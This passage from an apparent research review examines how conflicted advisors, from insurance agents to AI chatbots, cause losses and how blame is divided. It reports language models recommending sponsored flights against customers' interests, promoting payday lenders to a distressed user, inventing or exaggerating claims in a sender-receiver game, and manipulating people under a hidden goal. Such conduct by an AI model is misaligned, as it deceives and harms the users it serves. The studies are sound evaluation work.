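Outside the laboratory, the customer usually pays the commission indirectly, through the price or the fees. Egan (2019), in *Brokers versus Retail Investors*, studied convertible bonds that brokers sold to households. Customers often bought an expensive bond when a cheaper but otherwise identical one was available. Brokers typically earned about twice as much in fees for selling the more expensive bond.

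Comparing two nearly identical bonds, one worse than the other, gives an unusually clean measure of the customer's loss and the broker's gain, because tastes and attitudes to risk can't explain why someone would want the worse bond. The customer's loss is the difference in value between the bonds, and the difference in the broker's fees is the part of that loss the broker received.

Life insurance is harder to compare because the policies differ in more ways. In *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2013) sent trained auditors to ask insurance agents in India for recommendations. In the pilot visits, the auditors said they wanted cover against risk and preferred to save in a bank. The suitable product was term insurance, which pays out only if the customer dies during the term. Agents recommended it in 9% of these visits and recommended whole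 life or endowment policies, which combine insurance with savings, in 64%. Across the experiments, agents recommended products that were worse in every respect 60% to 90% of the time, depending on what the auditors said.

One insurer's ten-year policy cost 15,140 rupees a year and paid 137,782 rupees at the end. For the same yearly amount, a customer could have bought term insurance with about ten times as much cover for 3,409 rupees and put the rest into government savings certificates at 8% interest. The savings would have been worth 169,942 rupees after ten years, so a customer who took the agent's advice would end up 32,160 rupees poorer.

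Anagol and colleagues do not calculate how much of such a loss the agent receives, but their figures allow a rough estimate. For MetLife policies sold through one Indian bank, the first-year commission could be at most 35% of the premium for policies with savings and 25% for term policies. At those rates, the agent would earn about 5,300 rupees in the first year from the ten-year policy above and about 850 from the term policy. At 8% interest, the extra 4,450 rupees would grow to about 8,900 by the end of the ten years, a little over a quarter of the customer's loss.

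This estimate combines figures from different companies. It leaves out commissions after the first year and the insurer's own gain, although Indian agents at the time each sold for a single insurer. But some agents shared their commission with customers, in cash or in goods such as gold, which would reduce the transfer.

The auditors recorded recommendations but did not buy the policies, so the study measures what agents could gain if customers followed the advice. Many customers probably follow it, since about 90% of buyers in India use an agent and agents in the pilot recommended policies in proportions close to their market shares. Some buyers may value a policy that penalizes them for failing to save. Anagol and colleagues doubt that this explains the policies' popularity, because other Indian savings products offer similar discipline and better returns.

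An agent's expected gain also depends on the chance of closing the sale. In one experiment, auditors expressed an initial preference for a kind of policy that sometimes did not suit their needs. Agents responded to the mistaken preference as much as to the need, even when the suitable policy paid a higher commission. Anagol and colleagues suggest that contradicting a customer may lose the sale. If so, an agent may expect to gain more from recommending a policy with a lower commission that the customer is more likely to buy, and commission rates alone would not be enough to measure the agent's expected gain.

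Researchers also need to track what agents earn from all the products they sell, because agents may switch products when the rules change. From July 2010, Indian agents had to disclose their commissions on insurance policies linked to the stock market. They became much less likely to recommend these policies and turned to whole life policies, which paid higher commissions that they did not have to disclose. Commissions on the stock-linked policies alone would have suggested that the conflict was shrinking.

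The agents may have gained from bad advice without giving it deliberately. In the later version of the study, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017) added a survey of agents to examine how much commissions and limited product knowledge each contributed to the poor advice.

### Chatbots that recommend sponsored products

Most of the available figures for AI chatbots are potential transfers. Wu and colleagues calculated payoffs for the customer and the company that runs the flight-booking chatbot, but they assumed that the customer buys whatever the model recommends. The company receives its usual profit on the ticket plus a commission, which they set at 1%, 10% or 20% of the price.

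In the replication *Just Ask for a Table*, the sponsored flight costs $1,200 to $1,500 and the other flight costs $500 to $700. At the midpoints, a customer who buys the sponsored flight pays $750 more for a comparable journey. The company earns $270 from a 20% commission, just over a third of the difference. The other $480 goes to the airline, and some of it may cover higher costs. With a 1% commission, the company earns only $13.50, but the customer still pays $750 more.

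The company's gain depends on how often the model recommends the sponsored flight, how often customers follow the recommendation, and how much each sale pays. Wu and colleagues measured only the first of these. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the sponsored flight 83% of the time. With a 10% commission, this would earn the company about $112 per customer if everyone followed the recommendation, and $56 if half did.

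Some recommendations could not have earned a commission but could still have harmed the customer. In one test, the customer could afford only the cheaper flight, and the models still recommended the sponsored one 21.4% of the time on average. A customer who can't buy the sponsored flight may waste time on it or miss the cheaper seat.

The models also responded less consistently to the commission rate than to the customer's cost. This may be partly because many of them recommended the sponsored flight so often that a higher commission could hardly make them recommend it more. Whatever the reason, a company can't assume that a model will steer customers in proportion to the commission, and a researcher can't use the commission rate to estimate how often it steers them.

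The chatbot company's gain could be a particularly poor measure of harm when the product is a loan. In *Just Ask for a Table*, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o each promoted payday lenders to a user in financial distress in all 100 trials. The lender would collect the interest on such a loan, so the chatbot company's income might reflect only a small part of the borrower's loss.

A company with real customers can easily measure its own gain by comparing how many people book under two versions of its chatbot. Liu (2026), in *TourMart*, points out that this comparison doesn't measure the customer's loss. Bookings can rise because the chatbot found people better hotels or because it persuaded them to book worse ones that pay a higher commission.

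Liu proposes showing the same simulated traveler the same travel package twice, once with a sales message from a model given information about the commissions and once with a plain description. In 143 pairs, a traveler played by a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted the package 7.7 percentage points more often after the sales message. With Llama 3.1 8B as the traveler, the difference was 3.5 points, which could have been chance, but in a larger run of 270 pairs it was 3 points and statistically significant.

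These percentages don't show how often real travelers would change their minds. Liu used packages that the traveler was close to accepting or rejecting, where a message is most likely to make a difference. The final decision also came from a formula that limited the message's influence. The language model only supplied ratings of how the package seemed after the message, such as how well it fitted the traveler's needs.

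The extra bookings also have to be converted into money. To split the harm into transfer and waste, a researcher would need the commission on each extra booking and the difference between what the package was worth to the traveler and what it cost. Liu's simulation defines both, so it could support this calculation.

A sponsor can also gain at the expense of its competitors. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, persuasion changed which books participants chose but had little effect on how often they kept their book instead of taking a dollar. If these had been real sales at similar prices, much of the sponsors' extra income would probably have come from the publishers of the other books. The participants had little to lose, since almost everyone in a pilot study gave up their book for $2.

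## Dividing the loss between the advisor and the receiver

When an advisor recommends every product (q = 1), a receiver who believes the recommendations averages −2, compared with 4 under full information. Both parties contributed to the loss of 6, since the advisor hid which products were bad and the receiver acted on an uninformative recommendation. Researchers can divide the loss by working out what a calibrated receiver would have averaged in the same position.

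### Missing information and receiver error

A calibrated receiver ignores this advisor and gets 0, so 4 of the 6 lost is *missing information*, which no receiver could have avoided. The other 2 is *receiver error*, which comes from acting on worthless messages.

| | Calibrated receiver gets | Actual receiver gets | Missing information | Receiver error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 1, receiver believes | 0 | −2 | 4 | 2 |
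| q = 0.5, receiver follows | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| q = 0.5, receiver ignores | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

In the last row, the error of 1 is excess skepticism.

To find the calibrated payoff, the researcher collects all the cases in which the advisor sent a given message, finds the action that would have had the highest average payoff across them, and repeats this for every message. If there are only a few cases per message, it is safer to choose the actions using one part of the data and calculate their payoffs on the rest. Otherwise, chance patterns that nobody could have foreseen will inflate the calibrated payoff.

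A receiver who knows only what share of advisors are honest may have good reasons to follow a dishonest one, so the resulting error isn't always the receiver's fault. Information may also be missing because the advisor doesn't know the truth, which isn't the advisor's fault. An extra experimental arm, with an honest advisor who has the same knowledge as the dishonest one, separates the effect of the advisor's ignorance from the effect of manipulation.

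The earlier advisor's test is wrong 10% of the time, so even honest advice earns the receiver only 3. The advisor's ignorance accounts for a loss of 1. If the advisor instead says "buy" every time, a calibrated receiver gets 0, so manipulation adds a loss of 3. A believer gets −2, so receiver error adds another 2. The three losses sum to 6.

The researcher should score the honest arm with a calibrated receiver too. If half the participants in that arm ignored the advice, their average payoff would be only 1.5. Using this figure, the researcher would attribute a loss of 2.5 to the advisor's ignorance and 1.5 to manipulation.

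Asking an advisor to be honest may not produce a study arm with honest advice. Hasani Balyani and colleagues used an honesty prompt that did little to reduce the models' exaggeration, possibly because it still included the biased payoff rule. The exaggeration stopped only when the bias was set to zero, so removing the incentive is the more reliable method. With human advisors, that could mean paying a flat fee instead of a commission.

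### Why the split is not unique

The calculation so far corrects the receiver first and the advisor second. The opposite order gives a different answer, as the four possible payoffs show:

| | Receiver believes | Receiver is calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor always says "buy" | −2 | 0 |
| Advisor is honest | 4 | 4 |

The receiver's payoff starts at −2. If the receiver becomes calibrated first, the payoff rises by 2, and an honest advisor then adds the other 4. If the advisor becomes honest first, the payoff rises by all 6 at once, and calibration adds nothing, because a receiver who believes everything loses nothing when all the advice is true.

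The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain or cost, averages each party's contribution over the possible orders. The advisor contributes 4 in one order and 6 in the other, an average of 5. The receiver contributes 2 in the first of these orders and 0 in the second, an average of 1.

For the skeptic who ignores an advisor with q at 0.5, the order of correction matters even more. Correcting the receiver first recovers 1, and making the advisor honest then recovers 3. Making the advisor honest first recovers nothing, because the receiver still ignores the advice, and correcting the receiver then recovers all 4. The Shapley value assigns 1.5 to the advisor and 2.5 to the receiver, whereas the missing-information calculation assigned 3 to the advisor and 1 to the receiver.

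So a researcher who reports that "two thirds of the harm came from the advisor" has chosen an order, perhaps without noticing. It's better to publish all four payoffs so readers can calculate whichever split they need.

### Blame, remedies and predictions

The Shapley value is arguably the fair way to divide blame. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) proposes three conditions for sharing a group's blame among its members. The shares must add up to the total, people whose contributions are interchangeable must get equal shares, and nobody's share may fall when their contribution grows. Only the Shapley value satisfies all three. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) proves a similar result for agents who make a series of decisions.

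These conditions treat a lie and a trusting response to it as the same kind of contribution. Many people would assign the full 6 to the advisor because they think customers are entitled to honest advice, and trusting honest advice would have caused no loss. The receiver's share might seem larger if the advisor had openly displayed a record of recommending everything. These judgments depend on what the two parties owe each other, which averaging over orders doesn't settle.

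The useful figures for choosing a remedy are how much of the loss each change would recover alone and how much more it would recover when added to the other. For the believer, making the advisor honest recovers 6 and training the receiver recovers 2. Doing both still recovers 6, so money spent on training is wasted if the honesty rule works. For the skeptic, an honesty rule recovers nothing until receivers learn that advisors now obey it.

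*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) also uses different measures for different questions, with separate Shapley values for responsibility looking forward, before anyone has acted, and looking backward at how a particular game went. It warns against comparing values of different types. A regulator writing a rule needs the forward-looking values, while a court deciding one customer's claim needs the backward-looking ones.

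Predictions are harder than either, because they depend on how each party will react when the other changes.

### Advisors who respond to their receivers

Advisors lie because some receivers believe them, so a calculation that assumes more careful receivers but holds the advisor's behavior fixed can understate the loss from credulity.

Suppose half of all receivers believe every recommendation, and the other half know whether the advisor is honest and ignore one who isn't. An honest advisor would sell the good products to everyone and earn 1.2 per receiver. The advisor recommends everything instead, because that earns 1.5 per receiver even though only the believers buy. Believers then lose 2 on average and the other half lose nothing, so the average loss across all receivers is 1.

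Now a training course turns 20 of every 100 receivers from believers into careful receivers. If the advisor doesn't react, the average payoff rises by only 0.4. But recommending everything would earn the advisor just 0.9, so the advisor earns more by being honest, and every receiver gets 4. With the advisor's response included, the average gain is 5 per receiver. Most of it goes to people who never took the course, including those who were already careful and had been losing 4 each because other receivers believed the advisor.

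The example is favorable to receivers because it excludes the advisor's most profitable policy, which is to recommend just under two thirds of the bad products. That policy leaves receivers with almost no gain.

Making fewer investors credulous can increase the average loss. In the model of Kartik and colleagues, sophisticated investors decode the analyst's report, while believers take it at face value. The analyst inflates the report enough to raise the market's average response by the bias b, so if believers make up a share α of the market, each report is inflated by b/α. With squared-error payoffs, each believer loses (b/α)², and the average loss across all investors is b²/α, which rises as α falls.

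| Share who believe the report | Inflation | Loss per believer | Average loss per investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | b | b² | b² |
| 50% | 2b | 4b² | 2b² |
| 10% | 10b | 100b² | 10b² |

When teaching investors to decode reports cuts the share of believers from 50% to 10%, the analyst inflates more. This raises the average loss from 2b² to 10b² and leaves the remaining believers far worse off. If the analyst kept inflating by 2b, the average loss would fall to 0.4b².

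This result holds only on a scale with no upper limit, so it might suit price forecasts but not ratings out of five stars. It also assumes that the analyst cares only about the average response. Kartik and colleagues find the same inflation of b/α when the advisor faces a single receiver who believes with probability α, but in that case the advisor also loses. The advisor's expected loss is b²(1/α − 1), which is 9b² when the chance of a believer is one in ten. The advisor gets their ideal outcome only if the receiver is certain to believe.

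An advisor may exaggerate even when the receiver isn't credulous. Kartik and colleagues note that the advisor need only think, perhaps wrongly, that the receiver might be. They also show that reports can be inflated when everyone knows the receiver is sophisticated, if larger lies cost the advisor more. A researcher therefore can't infer from exaggerated messages that anyone is deceived by them.

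An experiment can measure the advisor's response directly. The researcher changes the receivers, tells the advisors about the change, and lets them choose their messages again. The difference between the two rounds of messages measures the response, which a calculation leaves out if it assumes the advisor's behavior stays fixed.

### Relying too much, or on the wrong advice

Studies of people who get advice from AI usually divide receiver error into over-reliance and under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure both, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. By that definition, a receiver who follows the advisor when q is 0.5 over-relies in 43% of purchases, even though following the advisor is their best option.

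Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that people can seem to rely on an AI advisor both too little and too much. When they do worse with the advisor than the AI does alone, they seem to be relying on it too little. Yet most of their errors turn out to be cases of accepting wrong advice, which is usually defined as relying too much.

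Their alternative starts from the receiver's judgment before the advice. The *reliance level* is the share of disagreements in which the receiver follows the advisor. Suppose a receiver and an advisor disagree about 100 products, so that one of them is right about each. The advisor earns a commission on 50 of the products and is usually wrong about those.

| | Advisor is right | Best policy | This receiver |
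|---|---|---|---|
| 50 products without a commission | 90% | Follow all 50 | Follows 40 |
| 50 products with a commission | 20% | Follow none | Follows 20 |
| Expected right answers | | 85 | 65 |

This receiver follows the advisor 60 times, when 50 would be best. Guo and colleagues calculate the best possible score for someone who also follows 60 times but picks the right cases. That person would follow all 50 recommendations that carry no commission and 10 of the others, and get 79 right. The *reliance loss*, from following too often, is therefore 85 − 79 = 6. The *discrimination loss*, from following the advisor in the wrong cases, is 79 − 65 = 14.

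They then divide both losses by the most that combining the two judgments could add. Always following the advisor would give 55 right answers and never following would give 45. A perfect combination would give 85, which is 30 more than always following. The reliance loss is 20% of those 30 answers and the discrimination loss is 47%.

Telling this receiver to trust the advisor less could harm them. If they followed 50 recommendations instead of 60 but were no better at choosing which ones to follow, their expected score would fall from 65 to about 62. To choose better, they need to know which products carry a commission.

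Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three earlier experiments. In one of them, Bansal and colleagues had people answer multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations of the AI's answers did not improve their scores further. The explanations helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, so Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations made people rely on the AI too much.

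The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this caused very little of their loss. Nearly all of it came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues conclude that explanations should help people see when the AI is likely to fail, which is a different aim from adjusting their overall trust in it.

The estimated discrimination loss may be too high because the main analysis treats the observed data as the full truth about how often the AI is right. When nearly every question is different, the ideal decision-maker in effect knows the answers in advance, which makes real people look poor at discriminating by comparison. Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a less demanding ideal that groups similar cases together, which makes the finding more credible.

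The AI in that experiment also had no stake in the answers. A conflicted advisor has a reason to make its bad recommendations look like its good ones, which should make discrimination harder. The advisor would then cause some of the discrimination loss, but the framework doesn't separate that share from the receiver's. The framework also requires a choice between two judgments, so it would need to be extended for cases like Crawford and Sobel's, where the receiver can settle on any number in between.

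### Several advisors and several receivers

A study with one advisor and one receiver can't show whether a bad result is typical of either. Researchers can learn more by *crossing* them, which means pairing every advisor with every receiver. The receiver is probably at fault if they do badly with all advisors, and the advisor is probably at fault if every receiver does badly with them. Some losses may arise only in particular pairs.

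Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026), in *Verification Required*, tested every sender-receiver pairing of five language models in a game called MixTalk. The sender knows 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and chooses which to mention and whether to be truthful. The receiver can pay to check some of the claims and must then estimate all the facts. If a fully reliable check exposes a lie, the sender gets no credit for persuasion. Each of the 25 pairings played 90 episodes, split evenly across 15 versions of the game.

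The receivers' payoffs varied widely. With 12 facts, the averages across all five senders were:

| Receiver | Accuracy | Cost of checks | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.83 | 1.03 | −0.20 |

The payoff is the accuracy minus the cost of checks, apart from rounding. GPT-4.1 mini lost because it paid far too much for checks; its estimates were about as accurate as the others'. Its behavior was closer to excessive caution, though a researcher who saw only the payoffs might have called it credulity.

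The senders' average payoffs, over both sizes of the game, lay between 0.45 and 0.52. These are the senders' own payoffs, so their narrow range does not show how much the choice of advisor matters to the receiver. To divide the receivers' losses, a researcher has to group the receivers' payoffs by sender.

Averages can also hide what happens in particular pairs. With 24 facts, no pairing was stable, because one side could always do better by switching to a different model. The best model for each role depended on which model filled the other, so part of the result can't be assigned to the sender or the receiver alone.

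Because the messages include free text and the receiver chooses its checks one by one, Mahmud and colleagues could not calculate what an ideal receiver would earn. They instead compared each receiver with the best of the five in the same episode against the same sender. Against their most difficult senders, GPT-5 mini fell short by about 0.19 on average and GPT-4.1 mini by 0.86. This method exaggerates the receiver's error, because the best result is picked after each episode and partly reflects luck. It also misses any mistake that all five models make.

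The study also provides evidence that advisors respond to receivers' defenses. When the researchers removed the checks and made claims free, Grok invented and exaggerated much more. When the receiver could see the truth about any fact Grok mentioned, it mostly stopped inventing things and left out unfavorable facts instead.

They also improved Grok's performance as a receiver by adding guidance to its prompt on which claims to check and how much to spend, based on what the most successful receivers had done. Its payoff rose by 3.6% overall, mainly because it spent less on checks. But they tested the improved receiver on the senders' original messages. Senders who knew that it now checked less might have lied more, so the 3.6% measures the gain against senders who don't adapt.

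Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, varied both sides of a debate. A sender tried to move a receiver's stance on a claim, measured on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). The senders included DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, and a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters, which the researchers also trained by reinforcement learning to persuade. The table shows the average shift after a single message:

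| Sender | Llama 3.1 8B receives | Qwen2.5 7B receives | Mistral 7B receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Llama, untrained | −0.01 | 0.61 | 1.21 |
| Small Llama, trained | 0.03 | 0.71 | 1.45 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 1.48 |

The size of the shift depended much more on the receiver than on the sender. Mistral moved by 1.21 points even for the weakest sender, so most of its shift after a message from DeepSeek-R1 probably had little to do with DeepSeek-R1's skill. Sending an irrelevant message as a control would show how much of the shift came from persuasion.

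Llama 3.1 8B had barely responded to single messages, but over three rounds of conversation it moved by 0.21 points for the untrained sender and 1.27 for DeepSeek-R1. Mistral moved by 1.34 and 1.81. Researchers who tested only single messages would have concluded that Llama was hard to persuade. The gap between the two senders was also less than half as large for Mistral as for Llama, so testing Mistral alone would have missed most of it.

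The table reports belief shifts, and many of the claims are matters of opinion with no known truth, so it can show which receivers are easily persuaded but not which ones lose as a result. Dividing a loss in the same way would need a crossed experiment with a known state and payoffs, as in MixTalk. The receivers are also small, older models, and current models may behave differently.

### Manipulative messages and their results

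The methods so far divide up a bad result, but some researchers argue that manipulation is a harm even without one. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *process harm*, which occurs whenever someone tries to bypass a person's reasoning, from *outcome harm*, which occurs only if the attempt changes what the person believes or does in a way that goes against their interests.

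Their team at Google DeepMind measured both in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro. In one condition, the model had a hidden goal and was told to use specific manipulative tactics. In another, it had the hidden goal but no such instructions, and was told not to deceive or make things up. A control group read one-sided information cards instead.

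The researchers measured process harm only in the policy conversations, using another language model to look for eight tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. The tactics appeared in 30.3% of responses when the tested model was told to use them and in 8.8% when it was given only the hidden goal.

Despite this gap, the policy results did not differ significantly between the two AI conditions. People in both were more likely than those who read the cards to strengthen their view, to switch sides and to agree to sign a petition. They were not significantly more likely to donate part of their bonus to a related cause.

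Results on the other topics were less uniform. In the investment task, instructions to manipulate made people more likely to strengthen their initial view, but did not significantly change how many switched sides or invested their bonus. In the supplement task, the instructions made people more likely to switch sides. The number of tactics predicted the result poorly. Sabour and colleagues likewise found that a list of psychological tactics added little to the effect of a hidden goal.

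Appeals to fear or guilt may have put participants off. Participants were less likely to shift in the direction the model was pushing when it used these appeals, and more likely to when it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on their surroundings. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear and guilt when a participant was already resisting. The researchers also did not correct for testing many combinations, so a few of these links could be due to chance.

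The policy results do not show that manipulation is harmless. Both AI conditions used a conflicted advisor with a hidden goal, so comparing them shows only the effect of the additional tactics. The cards were one-sided too, and without an honest-advisor arm, the study can't show how much the hidden goal itself changed people's choices. It also used changes in belief and behavior as a proxy for outcome harm, because the funds and supplements were fictitious and choosing one over another could not make anyone worse off.

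Which harm to measure depends on the purpose. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, which makes the outcome decisive. A company testing a model before release can observe the model's behavior much more easily than its eventual effects on customers. The researchers had hoped that counting manipulative tactics might give early warning of those effects, but their results give little support for this.

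Process harm also avoids the problem of order, because it depends only on what the advisor did. An advisor who tries to frighten a customer into a purchase does the same wrong whether or not the customer buys.

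## Testing whether receivers are too trusting

A receiver may follow bad advice because they are too trusting, but they may also have had good reason to think the advisor was honest, not known about the commission, or not been paying attention. All of these can lead to the same purchase, so an experiment has to separate them.

### Four tests for credulity

In the running example, 40% of products are good. A receiver who hears "buy" should believe the product is good with probability 1 if the advisor is honest, and with probability 0.57 if the advisor also recommends half of the bad products (q = 0.5).

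One test gives receivers the same message from a neutral advisor and from a conflicted one. If receivers know how both advisors behave, their belief should be 0.43 lower when the message comes from the conflicted advisor. If they report a belief of 0.95 for the neutral advisor and 0.85 for the conflicted one, the discount is only 0.10. The test assumes that receivers know how much the commission distorts the advice. If they know only that the advisor earns a commission, a small discount may be a reasonable guess.

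The experimenter can instead keep the advisor the same and reveal the conflict to a random half of the receivers. Suppose that uninformed receivers report 0.8 after "buy", while those who learn that q is 0.5 report 0.57. The uninformed receivers' error then came from a lack of information rather than poor judgment. If informed receivers read and understand the notice but still report 0.8, they are credulous. The test also requires that the advisor send both groups the same messages.

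Testing receivers with both true and false messages lets researchers measure general trust separately from the ability to tell good advice from bad. Suppose receivers follow 90% of correct recommendations and 80% of incorrect ones. If a warning lowers both figures by 30 percentage points, receivers have become less trusting but no better at telling the two apart. This comparison is fair only if receivers have some way to distinguish the messages. If the advisor says "buy" about every product, even a perfect reasoner with no other information would treat good and bad recommendations alike.

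The remaining test checks whether average actions are shifted toward the advisor's interest. It relies on a Bayesian receiver's beliefs averaging to the prior. If the receiver has to match the state, a number, and the advisor always wants a higher action, a calibrated receiver's average action should roughly equal the average state. A higher average suggests that advisors are misleading receivers. The test assumes that receivers know the prior and had a fair chance to learn what mix of advisors they face.

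### Students who knew about the conflict

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, ran a simplified version of Crawford and Sobel's game with students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The state s was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, each equally likely. The sender saw it and sent one of these numbers as a message, and the receiver then chose an action a from 1 to 9. With a bias of d, the payoffs in points were:

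Receiver: 110 − 10|s − a|^1.4

Sender: 110 − 10|s + d − a|^1.4

Everyone saw both players' payoffs, so the receivers' mistakes can't be due to ignorance of the conflict. No two students played each other more than once, which prevented senders from building a reputation.

The researchers used correlations to measure how closely messages followed the state and how closely actions followed the messages. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Each cell below gives the correlation predicted by the most informative equilibrium, then the observed correlation.

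| Bias d | State and message | Message and action | Receiver's payoff | Sender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 110.0 / 101.8 | 106.2 / 99.1 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 95.4 / 93.5 | 89.5 / 88.8 |
| 2 | 0.50 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 87.4 / 83.7 | 72.4 / 75.0 |
| 4 | 0 / 0.39 | 0 / 0.54 | 71.6 / 65.8 | 29.5 / 36.9 |

As the theory predicts, students communicated less when their interests were further apart. But except at the smallest bias, senders revealed more and receivers relied on the messages more than the equilibrium allows. Economists call this *overcommunication*, and the study was published as *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2006).

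Cai and Wang emphasize that average payoffs were nevertheless close to the equilibrium predictions. But the small difference matters at a bias of 4, because the equilibrium receiver ignores every message and chooses 5, so the predicted 71.6 is also what a receiver would earn without advice. Real receivers earned 5.8 points less than that, and senders earned 7.4 points more than predicted. At a bias of 2, receivers earned 83.7, so the advice helped them considerably.

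The loss at a bias of 4 is not robust. It disappeared in two further sessions where large errors reduced payoffs less, and receivers in those sessions earned about as much as they would have by ignoring the messages.

### Which benchmark makes them too trusting

At a bias of 4, any reliance on the messages is excessive by the equilibrium standard. But the senders in this experiment did not play the equilibrium, and their messages contained real information. For the 32 students who played 31 rounds at this bias, Cai and Wang calculated what different rules would have earned against the messages that senders actually sent:

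| Receiver's rule | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Take every message literally | 58.2 |
| What receivers actually did | 65.7 |
| Ignore every message | 71.6 |
| Best response to the actual messages | 76.6 |

The best response to these senders was to choose 2 after "1", 3 after "3" or "5", 4 after "7" and 6 after "9". An equilibrium receiver always chooses 5, so a receiver who chose 6 after "9" would look too trusting by comparison, despite making the best choice.

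Some trust was therefore justified, and a calibrated receiver would have earned 5 points more by using the messages than by ignoring them. The real receivers earned 10.9 points less than a calibrated receiver would have. But erratic choices also reduce payoffs, so this shortfall alone doesn't show that the receivers were too trusting.

### Average actions that drift upward

The drift test helps here because erratic choices leave the average unchanged if they are equally likely to be too high or too low. In Cai and Wang's tables for a bias of 4, the average state was 4.9, the average message was 7.2 and the average action was 5.6. Receivers thus corrected for about 70% of the exaggeration. Their average action was about right after the message "1" but too high after every other message. After "5", for instance, the average state was 3.3 and the average action was 4.3.

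*A Laboratory Test of the No-Policy-Bias Implication of the Crawford-Sobel Game* applies this test to Cai and Wang's data. In equilibrium, receivers' average action should be the same as if senders had sent no message. Every version of the experiment violated this prediction. The paper attributes this to people's tendency to underestimate how strategic others are, and suggests that journalists could influence their audiences for the same reason.

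Theory also predicts drift when some receivers are naive. *Non-Fully Strategic Information Transmission* adds honest senders and naive receivers to Crawford and Sobel's model. In equilibrium, messages are inflated but detailed, and the outcome is biased on average.

At least at first, receivers might reasonably have expected senders to be more honest than they were. But receivers saw the true state next to the message after each round, and they did not improve. In the 31-round session, they earned an average of 67.8 points in the first five rounds and 61.6 in the last six. Cai and Wang found no clear trend in between. Each student was the receiver in only about half of the rounds, so they might have needed more rounds to learn.

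### Reasoning a limited number of steps

*Level-k* models offer an explanation for this kind of trust. They assume that people think about their opponents but stop after a few steps. A level-0 player does the obvious thing, and a player at each higher level responds to opponents who think less far ahead. Cai and Wang, following earlier work by Crawford, defined the levels for a bias of 4 like this:

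| Level | Sender | Receiver |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reports the true state | Chooses the number in the message |
| 1 | Adds 4, up to a maximum of 9 | Corrects for the added 4 |
| 2 | Always says "9" | Always chooses 5 |

A level-1 sender wants a level-0 receiver to choose the state plus 4, so they report that number. A level-1 receiver expects this and chooses 1 after "5" and 3 after "7". After "9", they choose 7, because level-1 senders say "9" when the state is 5, 7 or 9. A level-2 sender says "9" every time to exploit that response, so a level-2 receiver ignores the message.

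A level-1 receiver knows about the conflict and corrects for it. But when a level-2 sender says "9", this receiver chooses 7, and the average state is only 5. Telling the receiver about the conflict again would not help. They would need to know how this sender behaves, perhaps from a record of past messages and outcomes.

Cai and Wang assigned students to a type if at least 60% of their choices were within one point of that type's choices. Of the 32 receivers, three were level 0, three were level 1 and eleven were level 2, a type indistinguishable from equilibrium play. Nine came closest to the best response to the actual messages, and six fitted no type. Few receivers took messages literally most of the time, so the upward drift doesn't mean that the typical receiver was gullible.

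The classification is rough. More than half of all messages at this bias were "9", after which a level-2 receiver chooses 5 and the best response is 6. With a margin of one point, many choices fit both types, as Cai and Wang acknowledge.

### Dislike of lying or limited reasoning

Receivers can trust senders who overcommunicate, but how long that trust stays justified depends on why the senders do it. Senders who dislike lying may stay honest, while those who tell the truth because they misjudge receivers may stop once they understand them better.

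Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, tried to separate these causes. In their main game, the state was Blue or Green with equal chances, and the sender could say "Blue", "Green" or "Either". The receiver then chose X, Y or Z. The payoffs were:

| Receiver's choice | If the state is Blue | If the state is Green |
|---|---|---|
| X | Sender 80, receiver 80 | Sender 30, receiver 10 |
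| Y | Sender 10, receiver 10 | Sender 10, receiver 80 |
| Z | Sender 50, receiver 50 | Sender 50, receiver 50 |

If receivers believed the messages, a sender who saw Green would say "Blue", because X pays the sender 30 and Y only 10. The messages therefore convey no information in equilibrium, and the receiver always chooses Z and earns 50. Real receivers earned 57.6 on average, which indicates overcommunication.

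To learn why, the researchers put 160 students in Hong Kong into teams of two. Teammates first wrote to each other about what they expected the other team to do, what their own team should choose and why. Each then made a choice, and the computer used one of the two at random, which gave students an incentive to share their real reasoning with their teammate.

True messages were the most profitable choice, given what the sender believed about receivers, in 93% of cases. Only 6% of senders' written explanations expressed a wish to be truthful for its own sake, while 95% mentioned payoffs. Concern for the receiver didn't seem to matter either. Senders knew whether a round would count toward the receivers' pay, and they sent true messages 81% of the time when it did and 79% when it didn't. Students' honesty in reporting dice rolls in a separate task also barely predicted their honesty in the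 game.

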